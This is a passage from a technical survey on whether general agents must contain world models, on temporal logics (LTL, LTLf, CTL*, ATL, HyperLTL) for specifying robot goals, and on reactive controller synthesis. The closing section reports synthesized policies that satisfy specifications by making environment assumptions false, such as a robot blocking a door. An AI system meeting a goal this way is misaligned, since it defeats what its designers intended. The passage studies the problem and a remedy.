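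This claim is stronger than an older theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which supposedly showed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy taking the same action in every state can count as a "model" in that theorem.

Their own theorem concerns goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal and the history so far and return the next action. Each goal is a temporal logic formula made of simple parts, and each part requires certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step or eventually. Parts can form a sequence, and the length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and alert them. The better option depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find an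 engineer.

An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. The definition requires only competence, so the agent doesn't have to plan or have beliefs.

The proof uses alternatives that work like bets. Suppose the robot is in the hallway, and each attempt to drive on to the ward succeeds with a probability P that we want to find out. We ask the robot either to beep now and then have at most k of its first 50 attempts succeed, or to flash its light now and then have more than k succeed. After each attempt the robot has to return to the hallway, which it can always do because the proof assumes that a robot that keeps retrying reaches any state with probability 1. The robot cannot influence whether an attempt succeeds, so its only decision is whether to beep or flash, and the right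 choice depends on P. The table shows the odds if P is 0.9.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.23 | 0.77 | flash |
| 44 | 0.38 | 0.62 | flash |
| 45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | beep |
| 46 | 0.75 | 0.25 | beep |

We ask the robot repeatedly, increasing k each time. A perfect agent switches from flashing to beeping at k = 45, and 45/50 gives the correct value of 0.9. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This holds at k = 44 and 45 but not at 43 or 46, so the agent's first beep must come at 44, 45 or 46, which puts the estimate between 0.88 and 0.92. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

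In general, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, since each attempt adds two parts and the opening signal adds one. For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error in estimating P is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0, 0.10 if δ = 0.5, and 0.22 if δ = 0.9. With δ = 0.9, goals ten times as deep would reduce this bound to about 0.07.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. The chance of taking the wrong door into the surgical corridor is P = 0.02. At n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.028, which is larger than P. A robot could meet this standard while acting as if the wrong door didn't exist, even though that door matters most for G ¬c.

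Planning computes a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues' theorem addresses the remaining problem, recovering the model from a policy and its goals.

### Immediate goals and the experiments

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability. The agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If the lift and the ramp are always equally likely to work, taking the lift every time is perfect, whether they work nine times in ten or one time in ten.

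Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. For the agents with the most experience, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The method still worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them.

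However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that questioning an agent can recover a model built into it, but does not show whether the method works as well on agents that learned without one.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, which is true in the sense that a general agent's policy must contain the information in a model. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with this information. The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot that does one job or only reacts to what is in front of it. Brooks could therefore be right about a robot that dodges trolleys but wrong about one that can carry out any order from a nurse.

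The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Hospitals don't meet these assumptions. For example, staff rearrange the furniture, which changes the transition probabilities, and a robot that falls down the stairs may be unable to return to the states it was in before.

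### How much of a model an agent needs

Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions or question the choice of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between beeping and flashing always does at least half as well as the best agent, so at δ = 1/2 its choices may reveal nothing.

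The extended proof even covers a robot that cannot see. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually make its 50 attempts, so only its first decision requires knowledge. Cifuentes also finds this odd, and attributes it to the goals referring to the true state of the world, which allows a robot to succeed without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, a blind robot could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about its surroundings. The result might also fail if the robot had to hurry.

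Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires agents to do well only on average, not on every goal. When an agent sees only part of its world, the bets are about future observations. If two histories call for opposite bets, a capable agent needs a memory that distinguishes them, even if its current observation is the same after both. For example, a hospital robot that can't see into its own medicine compartment has to remember whether it has been to the pharmacy. These simple bets reveal only whether an outcome is more likely than not, so finding its actual probability requires bets at many different odds. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

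Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the original class of goals "feels unnatural". A nurse, for example, is unlikely to ask for at most 45 successes out of 50. They instead calculate how much the best policy for a single reward function tells us about an unknown world. If every possible world is equally likely beforehand, the amount in bits is exactly the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that depend only on the current state, and each is best in an equal share of the possible worlds, so learning which one is best provides about 46 bits. A full model of that world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent that is perfect at one job may contain only a small part of the model.

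An agent that does many jobs may not need the full model either. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for the actions that a situation affords, meaning those likely to have their intended result. For example, a situation affords picking up a block if the robot's hand is next to it, but not if the hand is across the room. An agent that is competent with the afforded actions must contain a model of them, but not necessarily of any others.

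Such a partial model can also make planning much faster. If only one sequence of five actions solves a task, a planner that guesses among ten actions at each step needs 100,000 tries on average, while one that guesses among only three needs 243. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that rearranges three blocks, using a language model to predict the result of each action. A search over all actions found no solution within its limit of four simulations, whereas a search over only the actions in the partial model needed 2.75 on average, though this was measured over only four runs. If the partial model leaves out an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds, so Khetarpal and colleagues propose a planner that occasionally tries the omitted actions.

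## Temporal logic for goals, prohibitions and orderings

Linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas describe whole traces, so they can forbid an agent from entering the surgical corridor, which a basic PDDL goal cannot do. LTL developed from the logic Pnueli proposed for programs. The formulas F w ∧ G ¬c and F (p ∧ F w) are both written in LTL.

### Grammar and meaning

LTL needs only four operators. If a is any atomic proposition, the grammar is

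φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

X means "at the next step" and U means "until". To define what a formula means, number the steps of a trace σ from 0 and write σ, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step i of σ":

- σ, i ⊨ a if a is in the set at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ does not hold at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both φ and ψ hold at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ if φ holds at step i + 1.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k.

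A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The other operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and φ → ψ for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ). Since k can equal i, the present counts as part of the future, so F w is true of a robot already at the ward.

Take the formula F (p ∧ F w) and the delivery run from dock to pharmacy to ward and home. We evaluate the innermost part at every step first and then work outwards:

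| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's place | dock | hallway | pharmacy | hallway | ward | hallway | dock |
| F w | true | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| p ∧ F w | false | false | true | false | false | false | false |
| F (p ∧ F w) | true | true | true | false | false | false | false |

The last row is true at step 0, so the run satisfies the formula.

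### The robot's specification, piece by piece

F w sends the robot to the ward and G ¬c keeps it out of the corridor. Now suppose that nurses are tired of walking over to unload a robot that turns out to be empty, so the robot must not appear at the ward before it has been to the pharmacy. F (p ∧ F w) looks as if it requires this, but it doesn't. Consider a robot that drives to the ward, then to the pharmacy and then to the ward again:

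{d}, ∅, {w}, ∅, {p}, ∅, {w}, …

The robot is at the pharmacy at step 4 and at the ward at step 6, so the formula is true. It requires a visit to the ward after the pharmacy but doesn't restrict what happens earlier. The formula that forbids the early visit is

¬w U p

On this trace p first holds at step 4, but w already holds at step 2, so the formula is false.

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, describe the same problem with a kitchen and an office, and think an expert could miss it. It also occurs in automatic translation. Schön and colleagues translate "visit street 5, then house 4" as F (street_5 ∧ F house_4), which a robot can satisfy by visiting house 4 first, as long as it returns there after visiting street 5. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the speaker meant "then" to rule out the earlier visit.

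Like the rule against booking travel before the budget is approved, ¬w U p has a side effect. It requires the robot to visit the pharmacy even on a day without orders. Weak until, written W, removes this requirement. The formula φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so the robot satisfies ¬w W p if it visits neither place.

The formula covers only the first trip, though. Once the robot has been to the pharmacy, it can visit the ward empty as often as it likes. To cover later trips, one could write G (w → X (¬w W p)): after every visit to the ward, no further visit until the robot has been to the pharmacy. Menghi and colleagues use a clause much like this for patrols. It works if every step of the trace is a move to a new place. If the robot spends two steps at the ward while staff unload it, the second step already violates the formula. The rule should apply only when the robot leaves:

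G ((w ∧ X ¬w) → X (¬w W p))

The robot also has to respond to orders. Let r stand for "a nurse orders a delivery". Then G (r → F (p ∧ F w)) requires a trip to the pharmacy and then to the ward after every order. But one trip can satisfy this formula for ten orders. No LTL formula can require as many trips as there have been orders, because that would require counting an unlimited number of outstanding orders.

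Finally, the robot should keep returning to its dock. F d requires only one visit. G F d requires that at every step a visit to the dock is still to come (or is happening now), so the visits never end. For a patrol of several places, one conjoins a formula of this kind for each of them. The whole specification is now

G ¬c ∧ (¬w W p) ∧ G ((w ∧ X ¬w) → X (¬w W p)) ∧ G (r → F (p ∧ F w)) ∧ G F d

### Safety and liveness

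The first three parts of this formula forbid something, and a monitor can detect when the robot violates them. The last two only require something to happen eventually, so a robot that hasn't been to its dock for a year may still comply.

Alpern and Schneider turned this difference into two definitions. A safety property is one where every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the robot has entered the surgical corridor, for example, nothing it does later will make G ¬c true. A liveness property is one where every finite beginning can be continued into a trace that satisfies the property. However long the robot has stayed away from the dock, it could still go back and return regularly from then on.

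"Safety" here has little to do with harm. "The robot never delivers any medicine" is a safety property, and so is serving requests in order of arrival. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. F w ("the robot is eventually at the ward") is a liveness property, but "the robot is at the ward within ten steps" is a safety property, because any failure is evident by the eleventh step.

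Some properties are neither. A robot can violate ¬w U p by going to the ward too early, which no continuation repairs, or by never going to the pharmacy, which no finite beginning reveals. The formula is equivalent to (¬w W p) ∧ F p, a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces splits in this way. They used topology, in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense sets, but the idea also works in plain terms:

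1. Take any property P, and call a finite beginning hopeless if none of its continuations is in P.
2. Let S contain the traces that have no hopeless beginning. S is a safety property, because a trace outside S has a hopeless beginning, and every other trace that starts the same way is outside S too.
3. Let L contain the traces in P and all traces outside S. L is a liveness property. A beginning that is not hopeless has a continuation in P, and all continuations of a hopeless one are outside S, so they are in L.
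4. A trace that is in both S and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both.

The split is useful because the two kinds of property need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of moves left to reach the ward.

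Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states, so liveness requirements can contradict each other. For example, F G d ("from some point on, the robot stays at the dock") and F G ¬d ("from some point on, it stays away") are both liveness properties. Whatever the robot has done so far, it can still satisfy either one, but not both.

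### Tasks that end

Deliveries and shifts end, but the definitions above apply only to infinite traces. If someone switches the robot off before it reaches the ward, the finite trace it leaves therefore does not violate F w under those definitions.

One way to apply LTL to a run that ends is to repeat the last state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do. This is also the usual choice in planning. Bauer and Haslum defend it in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* because classical planning already assumes that nothing changes once the plan is over. The other way is to redefine the operators, as in LTL on finite traces (LTLf). There, φ U ψ requires ψ to hold by the last step, and X φ is true only if there is a next step and φ holds there. A robot that has not reached the ward by the end of its shift violates F w, and one that has stayed out of the corridor satisfies G ¬c.

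Bauer and Haslum prove that the two remedies can differ only on formulas that contain X. For example, when the trace ends with the robot parked at the dock, X d is true in the last state if that state repeats, but false in LTLf because there is no next step.

Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that G F d requires only that the robot is at the dock at the last step, because every step must have a visit to the dock at or after it and nothing comes after the last one. F G d has the same meaning. A patrol formula such as G F p ∧ G F w therefore cannot be satisfied, since the robot cannot finish its shift in two places. G (r → F (p ∧ F w)) still has a sensible meaning, which is that the robot must answer every order before the shift ends.

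PDDL3, a later version of PDDL, lets the writer of a planning problem state constraints on the whole course of a plan. Bauer and Haslum give the LTL formula for each of them. "Always not in the corridor" is G ¬c, and the constraint "sometime-before" expresses the ordering rule ¬w W p directly. PDDL3 does not allow nested temporal operators, so the writer cannot write F (p ∧ F w). Small as the language is, it can still express requirements that no finite plan can meet. For example, "whenever the robot is at the dock it later leaves, and whenever it is away it later returns" must fail at the last step.

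Neither LTL nor LTLf can express the requirement that the robot's camera takes a photo at every second step, whatever it does in between. Regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use for text, can express this easily, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and". De Giacomo and Vardi combine regular expressions with LTLf in linear dynamic logic on finite traces, where a regular expression can describe the steps that lead to some condition. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is no harder in this logic than in LTLf in terms of computational complexity, since both problems are PSPACE-complete.

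### Catalogues of patterns

In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected more than 500 specifications of hardware and software and found that most were instances of a short list of patterns, such as "this never happens" or "this always follows that". Each pattern can be given a scope, which is the part of the run it applies to, such as everything before a certain event. Someone writing a specification picks a pattern and a scope, then copies the matching formula.

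Menghi and colleagues did the same for mobile robots. They went through 306 robotics papers, extracted 245 requirements written in English and arrived at 22 patterns for moving around, avoiding places and reacting to events. Four of their patterns are possible meanings of "visit the pharmacy and the ward":

| Pattern | Formula | Pharmacy, ward | Pharmacy, hallway, pharmacy, ward | Ward, pharmacy, ward | Ward, pharmacy |
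|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | F p ∧ F w | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Sequenced visit | F (p ∧ F w) | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Ordered visit | F (p ∧ F w) ∧ (¬w U p) | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Strict ordered visit | The same, with only one visit to the pharmacy before the ward | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Menghi and colleagues then collected 1,251 existing formulas from robotics tools and publications and could build 1,154 of them, or 92%, from the patterns. This is good coverage of what specialists already write, but weaker evidence about what hospitals or warehouses need, because the catalogue deals with how robots move and when they act, and people who find LTL too difficult don't publish formulas. In 2026, Schön and colleagues similarly found that eight patterns were enough for 674 of the 678 formulas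 in one data set, although they chose the patterns after looking at the formulas.

A catalogue prevents an author from writing F (p ∧ F w) when they mean an ordered visit, but it doesn't show which row of the table the nurse had in mind.

### What remains possible

LTL describes one trace at a time, so it can't express a requirement about what a robot could do but may never do. *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (Zhao, 2010) gives the example of a robot that must always be within two steps of a charging station on its way to a destination. The robot doesn't have to go to the station, so its trace might not include one.

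Branching-time logics, the family to which Rao and Georgeff's logic of intention belongs, can express this. They add two operators to those of LTL: E φ means that some path from the current state satisfies φ, and A φ means that every path does. For the hospital robot, the requirement is

(d ∨ E X d ∨ E X E X d) U w

A specification can require the robot to stay within two moves of the dock until it reaches the ward. CTL* allows A ("on every path") and E ("on some path") anywhere in a formula. CTL, a smaller logic that is easier to check, requires an A or E directly in front of every temporal operator. LTL cannot express the CTL formula A G E F d, "the robot can always get back to the dock", and CTL cannot express the LTL formula F G d, "from some point on the robot stays at the dock".

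### Trying one's best

Even CTL* fails on a very ordinary instruction. Baral and Zhao, in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, consider an agent whose owner wants it to try its best to reach a state where some proposition is true. Their example is abstract, and Zhao later refined it. Moved to the hospital with the ward upstairs, the refined version goes like this:

- At the start, the robot has the medicine and can either switch itself off or drive to the lift. On the way it may break down for good. If it arrives, it finds the lift either working or out of order.
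- If the lift works, the robot can take it, which is certain to succeed, or try the wide ramp. The wide ramp is often blocked, in which case the robot comes back and can try again.
- If the lift is out of order, the robot can try the wide ramp or the narrow ramp. On the narrow ramp, it either gets through or gets stuck for good.

Trying one's best here means driving to the lift, taking it if it works, and otherwise trying the wide ramp until it is free. With m for "the medicine is at the ward", the LTL goal F m is too strong, because the robot might break down on the way, so no policy guarantees delivery. In CTL*, E F m is too weak. It is true at the start because a path to the ward exists, so even a robot that switches itself off satisfies it. A F m is also too strong. It is false even when the robot is in front of a working lift, because it covers every path, including those on which the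 robot ignores the lift.

Baral and Zhao trace the problem to A and E, which range over everything that could happen in the building rather than over what could happen under the robot's policy. They add two operators, Aπ and Eπ, which cover only the paths that the policy π allows. Eπ F m now rejects the robot that switches itself off. The new operators also allow fallback goals such as

Aπ G ((E F m → Eπ F m) ∧ (¬E F m → Aπ F d))

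As long as delivery is possible, the policy must keep it possible, and once delivery becomes impossible, the policy must return the robot to the dock.

Eπ F m still accepts a robot that takes the narrow ramp when the wide one would do. Zhao proves that these operators cannot express some goals of this type. For example, one building might have a reliable lift and a ramp that sometimes turns the robot back, while a second building has only the ramp. A robot that always uses the ramp tries its best in the second building but not in the first. Yet the paths it might follow are the same in both, because it stays downstairs until an attempt at the ramp succeeds, if one ever does. The set of paths possible under any choice of actions is also the same, because taking the lift produces the same path as a successful attempt at the ramp. A formula about paths therefore has the same truth value in both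 buildings.

What differs is the policies available. Zhao therefore adds an operator EP, "there is a policy such that", and writes conditions like

Aπ G (EP Aπ F m → Aπ F m)

Inside the scope of EP, Aπ refers to the policy that EP introduces. Elsewhere it refers to the robot's own policy. So if some policy would guarantee delivery from any state the robot's policy can reach, the robot's policy must guarantee it from that state too. Two more conditions have the same form, one for policies that have at least a chance of delivery and one for policies that never lose that chance, which are the strong cyclic plans described earlier. The table shows which policies meet each condition.

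| Policy | Has a chance if any policy has | Guarantees delivery if any policy does | Never loses its chance if any policy can avoid losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift if it works, otherwise the wide ramp | yes | yes | yes |
| Lift if it works, otherwise the narrow ramp | yes | yes | no |
| Wide ramp in either case | yes | no | yes |
| Wide ramp if the lift works, otherwise the narrow ramp | yes | no | no |
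| Switch off at the start | no | yes | yes |

Only the first policy meets all three. The robot that switches itself off meets the last two because it never reaches a place from which any policy could guarantee delivery or be certain to keep a chance of delivering.

Zhao offers the conjunction as one way to formalize "try your best". It compares policies only by what is possible and what is certain, so it treats a ramp that works one time in a hundred the same as one that works 99 times in a hundred. Probabilistic logics can distinguish the two. The result also depends on which policies are allowed. Zhao first considers policies that depend only on the current state, then shows that allowing policies with memory changes which goals an agent can meet.

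### Several agents and several runs

Suppose a fire door blocks the way to the ward, and only a porter can open it. The robot then needs the porter's help to deliver the medicine. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), developed by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, replaces A and E with an operator that names a group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨robot, porter⟩⟩ F m means that the two have a joint strategy that gets the medicine to the ward whatever everyone else does. This is true here, but ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F m is false. Léveillé's tool generates AgentSpeak plans from formulas of this kind.

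One can also treat chance as a second player who decides, for instance, whether the ramp is blocked. Zhao shows how to translate uncertain actions into such a game, but argues that ATL still does not distinguish between everything that could happen and what could happen under the policy the agent is following.

Some requirements compare whole runs with each other. Suppose that nobody watching the robot should be able to tell from its movements whether it is carrying a controlled drug. If the robot always avoids the main hallway when it carries morphine, a thief can learn to recognize those trips, even though each trip is acceptable by itself. No set of acceptable traces can express this requirement, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on the other traces the robot can produce. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in 2008. A property is a set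 of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces.

HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses hyperproperties by giving the traces names. Let k stand for "today's order is for a controlled drug". The requirement is then

∀t₁ ∃t₂ . (k₁ ↔ ¬k₂) ∧ G ((p₁ ↔ p₂) ∧ (w₁ ↔ w₂) ∧ (d₁ ↔ d₂))

where p₁ means that p holds in trace t₁. For every run with one kind of order, there must be a run with the other kind in which the robot is at the pharmacy, the ward and the dock at exactly the same steps. The thief's trick of watching the hallway requires one more proposition, for being in the main hallway, since the formula compares only the places it mentions. A monitor that sees a single run can never find a violation, so an engineer has to compare recorded runs or analyse a model of the robot.

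## Computing behaviour that satisfies a formula

Synthesis computes a policy from a temporal logic formula and a dynamics model, so nobody has to write the policy by hand. If the model is accurate, every run of the policy satisfies the formula, so nobody has to verify the policy afterwards.

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe the standard method. In outline, it goes like this:

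1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the trace and records how far the task has got.
2. Combine the automaton with the dynamics model.
3. Search the combination for a way to succeed, treating the environment as an opponent wherever it can interfere.
4. Read off the robot's actions.

### One delivery, worked through

The task F (p ∧ F w) ∧ G ¬c requires a robot to go to the pharmacy, then to the ward, and never enter the surgical corridor. Suppose the hallway has two doors to the ward. The near door is beside the entrance to the corridor, and a robot that aims for it may end up in the ward or the corridor. The far door always leads to the ward. Every other move succeeds. The robot can also wait where it is, or turn into the corridor from the dock, the pharmacy or the ward.

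The automaton for this formula needs four states. It starts in "empty" and changes state according to where the robot is:

| Automaton state | At the pharmacy | At the ward | In the corridor | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | loaded | empty | failed | empty |
| loaded | loaded | delivered | failed | loaded |
| delivered | delivered | delivered | failed | delivered |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

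This is a Büchi automaton, the usual kind for infinite traces. It accepts a trace if reading that trace takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. Here the only accepting state is "delivered", and the only state it can move to from there is "failed", so the automaton accepts exactly the traces that reach "delivered" and stay there.

Next, we pair each place with each automaton state. This gives 20 pairs, of which 15 can occur. The pair (ward, loaded) cannot, for example, because arriving at the ward with the medicine changes "loaded" to "delivered". The robot starts in (dock, empty).

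Now the search becomes a game. The robot picks an action, and if the action has several possible outcomes, the environment picks one. We work backwards from success. The initial set contains the pairs in which the robot has already delivered, since it can wait there forever. We then keep adding pairs in which the robot has an action whose every outcome is already in the set. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, write the rule as

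Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ PreC(Winᵢ)

where PreC(S), the controllable preimage of S, contains the states from which the agent can force the game into S in one step.

| Round | Pairs added | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "delivered" with the dock, hallway, pharmacy or ward | wait |
| 1 | (hallway, loaded) | take the far door |
| 2 | (pharmacy, loaded), (dock, loaded) | drive to the hallway |
| 3 | (hallway, empty) | drive to the pharmacy |
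| 4 | (dock, empty), (ward, empty) | drive to the hallway |

Round 5 adds no pairs, so the search stops. The ten pairs in the table form the winning region, and the other five all contain "failed". Since (dock, empty) is in the winning region, the robot can guarantee the task, and the last column of the table is its policy. The policy never uses the near door because it can lead to the corridor. The automaton serves as the robot's memory, so in the hallway the robot heads for the pharmacy if it is empty and for the far door if it is loaded.

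If every action had a single outcome, there would be no opponent, and an ordinary graph search could find a plan. The search would look for a path that leads into a loop through an accepting state. If any plan satisfies the formula, one of this form does too. For the patrol G F p ∧ G F w, the robot drives from the dock into the hallway and then repeats pharmacy, hallway, ward, hallway forever.

Without the far door, (hallway, loaded) would never join the winning region, and neither would the starting pair. The game doesn't model probabilities, so the result is the same whether the near door leads to the corridor one time in fifty or one time in two. Other methods maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

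### Why the automaton gets large

Solving the game takes time polynomial in its size, but the game can be very large. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. The function 2^(2ⁿ) is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

One exponential increase in the automaton's size comes from tracking which parts of the formula the rest of the trace must still satisfy. A formula with n parts has up to 2ⁿ combinations of such parts, and the automaton may need a state for each.

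The other exponential comes from guessing. For F G d ("from some point on, the robot stays at the dock"), a small automaton can guess at some step that the robot has just parked for good, then check that it never leaves. This is harmless when the robot controls everything, because the search can choose the right moment for the guess. In a game, the environment might respond to the guess by sending the robot away. The automaton therefore has to be deterministic, with one next state for each input, so it must follow all possible guesses at once. If the guessing automaton has 2ⁿ states, there are 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states to account for.

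### GR(1) and the first robot controllers

In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published a much faster algorithm for a restricted class of formulas called General Reactivity(1), or GR(1). Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, adapted it to robots. Their specifications have the form "assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the robot", and each side may contain:

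- conditions on the starting state
- rules of the form G B, where B concerns only the current step and the next one
- goals of the form G F B, where B concerns only the current step

This form makes the large automaton unnecessary. The rules determine which moves each player can make, and each goal is a set of states that the game has to keep revisiting. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a running time proportional to n³, where n is the number of states in the game, but n can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Twenty yes-or-no propositions allow about a million states. In 2009, their program took about an hour on a desktop computer to produce a controller with 50,000 states.

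GR(1) cannot express F G d. It cannot express F (p ∧ F w) directly either, but a specifier can add a proposition "delivered" that becomes true after the two visits and stays true, and then require G F delivered. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that most of the specifications they came across were already in GR(1) form or could be rewritten to fit it.

In their first example, a robot looks for Nemo in four of a building's twelve regions. If it finds him, it must stay put and turn on its camera, and if he disappears, it must turn off the camera and resume the search. The goal for region 1 is G F (r₁ ∨ s), where r₁ means the robot is in region 1 and s means it senses Nemo. The goals for the other three regions have the same form. The environment assumption is that s can change only while the robot is in one of the four regions. The resulting automaton determines which region the robot enters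 next, and a low-level controller steers it there without passing through a third region.

A harder example has 35 regions and ten rules for herding dogs, cats and mice to their meeting places. At first, the rules required the robot to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse, and any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat. It could not herd a dog and a cat together. The synthesis program produced no controller, because the robot cannot satisfy these rules when a dog and a cat appear at the same moment. Once the cat rule made an exception for dogs, the program produced a controller. In a sample run, the robot led a dog and a mouse at the same time, which no rule forbids, and dropped the dog off first.

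Cars were another early application. The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge was a competition for driverless cars in city traffic, organized by the US military's research agency. In a qualifying event, Alice, the California Institute of Technology's car, got stuck stuttering in the middle of an intersection and nearly caused a collision because its subsystems interacted badly. Wongpiromsarn (2010) names work on the Challenge as a main motivation for a doctoral thesis there. In *Automatically synthesizing a planning and control subsystem for the DARPA urban challenge*, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2008) computed a subsystem that engineers can change quickly and that provably follows the traffic laws while interacting with other vehicles. The proof concerns the design, so it is weaker evidence than a record of safe driving would be.

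For larger problems, Wongpiromsarn and others later developed receding-horizon synthesis, which plans a limited distance ahead and replans as the robot moves. Tumova and colleagues note that such shortcuts often weaken the guarantee that the method will find a solution whenever one exists.

### Specifications that no policy can satisfy

A specification is realizable if some policy satisfies it whatever the environment does. According to Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, synthesis produces either a controller or a proof that the specification is unrealizable. A contradiction such as F w ∧ G ¬w is unrealizable, and so is an order to drive between two places with no route between them. A specification that many traces satisfy is also unrealizable if the environment can prevent all of them.

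Suppose staff sometimes close the far door, and let o stand for "the far door is open". At each step the door opens or closes before the robot moves, and the robot can go through only if the door is open. The delivery task is now unrealizable, because the door could stay closed forever. In such cases, the tool used in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) can compute a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat every policy. Here the counter-strategy is to keep the far door closed and to send the robot into the corridor if it tries the near door.

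The specifier can weaken the task, give the robot a new skill (such as opening doors) or add an environment assumption. The obvious assumption is G F o, that the door keeps opening. The specification becomes

G F o → (F (p ∧ F w) ∧ G ¬c)

and a robot that waits in the hallway until the door opens satisfies it.

The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume. If Nemo appears in a region that the specification rules out for him, or if someone picks the robot up and moves it, their controller will most likely have no next step, and the robot will stop. They also assume perfect sensors.

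### Satisfying the formula by breaking the assumption

The robot can also satisfy the new formula by blocking the far door, if that door swings out into the hallway and can't open while the robot is parked against it. Parking there forever makes G F o false. An implication with a false first half is true, so the robot satisfies the formula without delivering anything. It could even drive through the surgical corridor on its way to the door, because G ¬c is part of the guarantee. GR(1) synthesis prevents the robot from entering the corridor, since it treats prohibitions as rules of the game, but it doesn't prevent the robot from blocking the door.

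*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that synthesis programs regularly produce policies that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions fail. In one example, a robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners of a maze with two rows of three cells, where only the middle column connects the rows. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners, so it can't block the middle forever. A sensible robot would wait for the obstacle to pass. The policy computed by slugs, a standard GR(1) program, instead sends the robot into the middle passage or onto one of the obstacle's corners, where it stays forever. This prevents the obstacle from finishing its rounds, so the assumption fails.

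A specifier could forbid the robot from parking against the door, but relying on such rules means foreseeing every way of breaking every assumption. Majumdar and colleagues instead add a general requirement they call non-conflictingness, meaning that at every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumptions. For the door, this is A G E F o, "it always remains possible for the door to open". LTL cannot express this, just as it cannot express A G E F d, so Majumdar and colleagues had to change the algorithm instead of adding the requirement to the formula.

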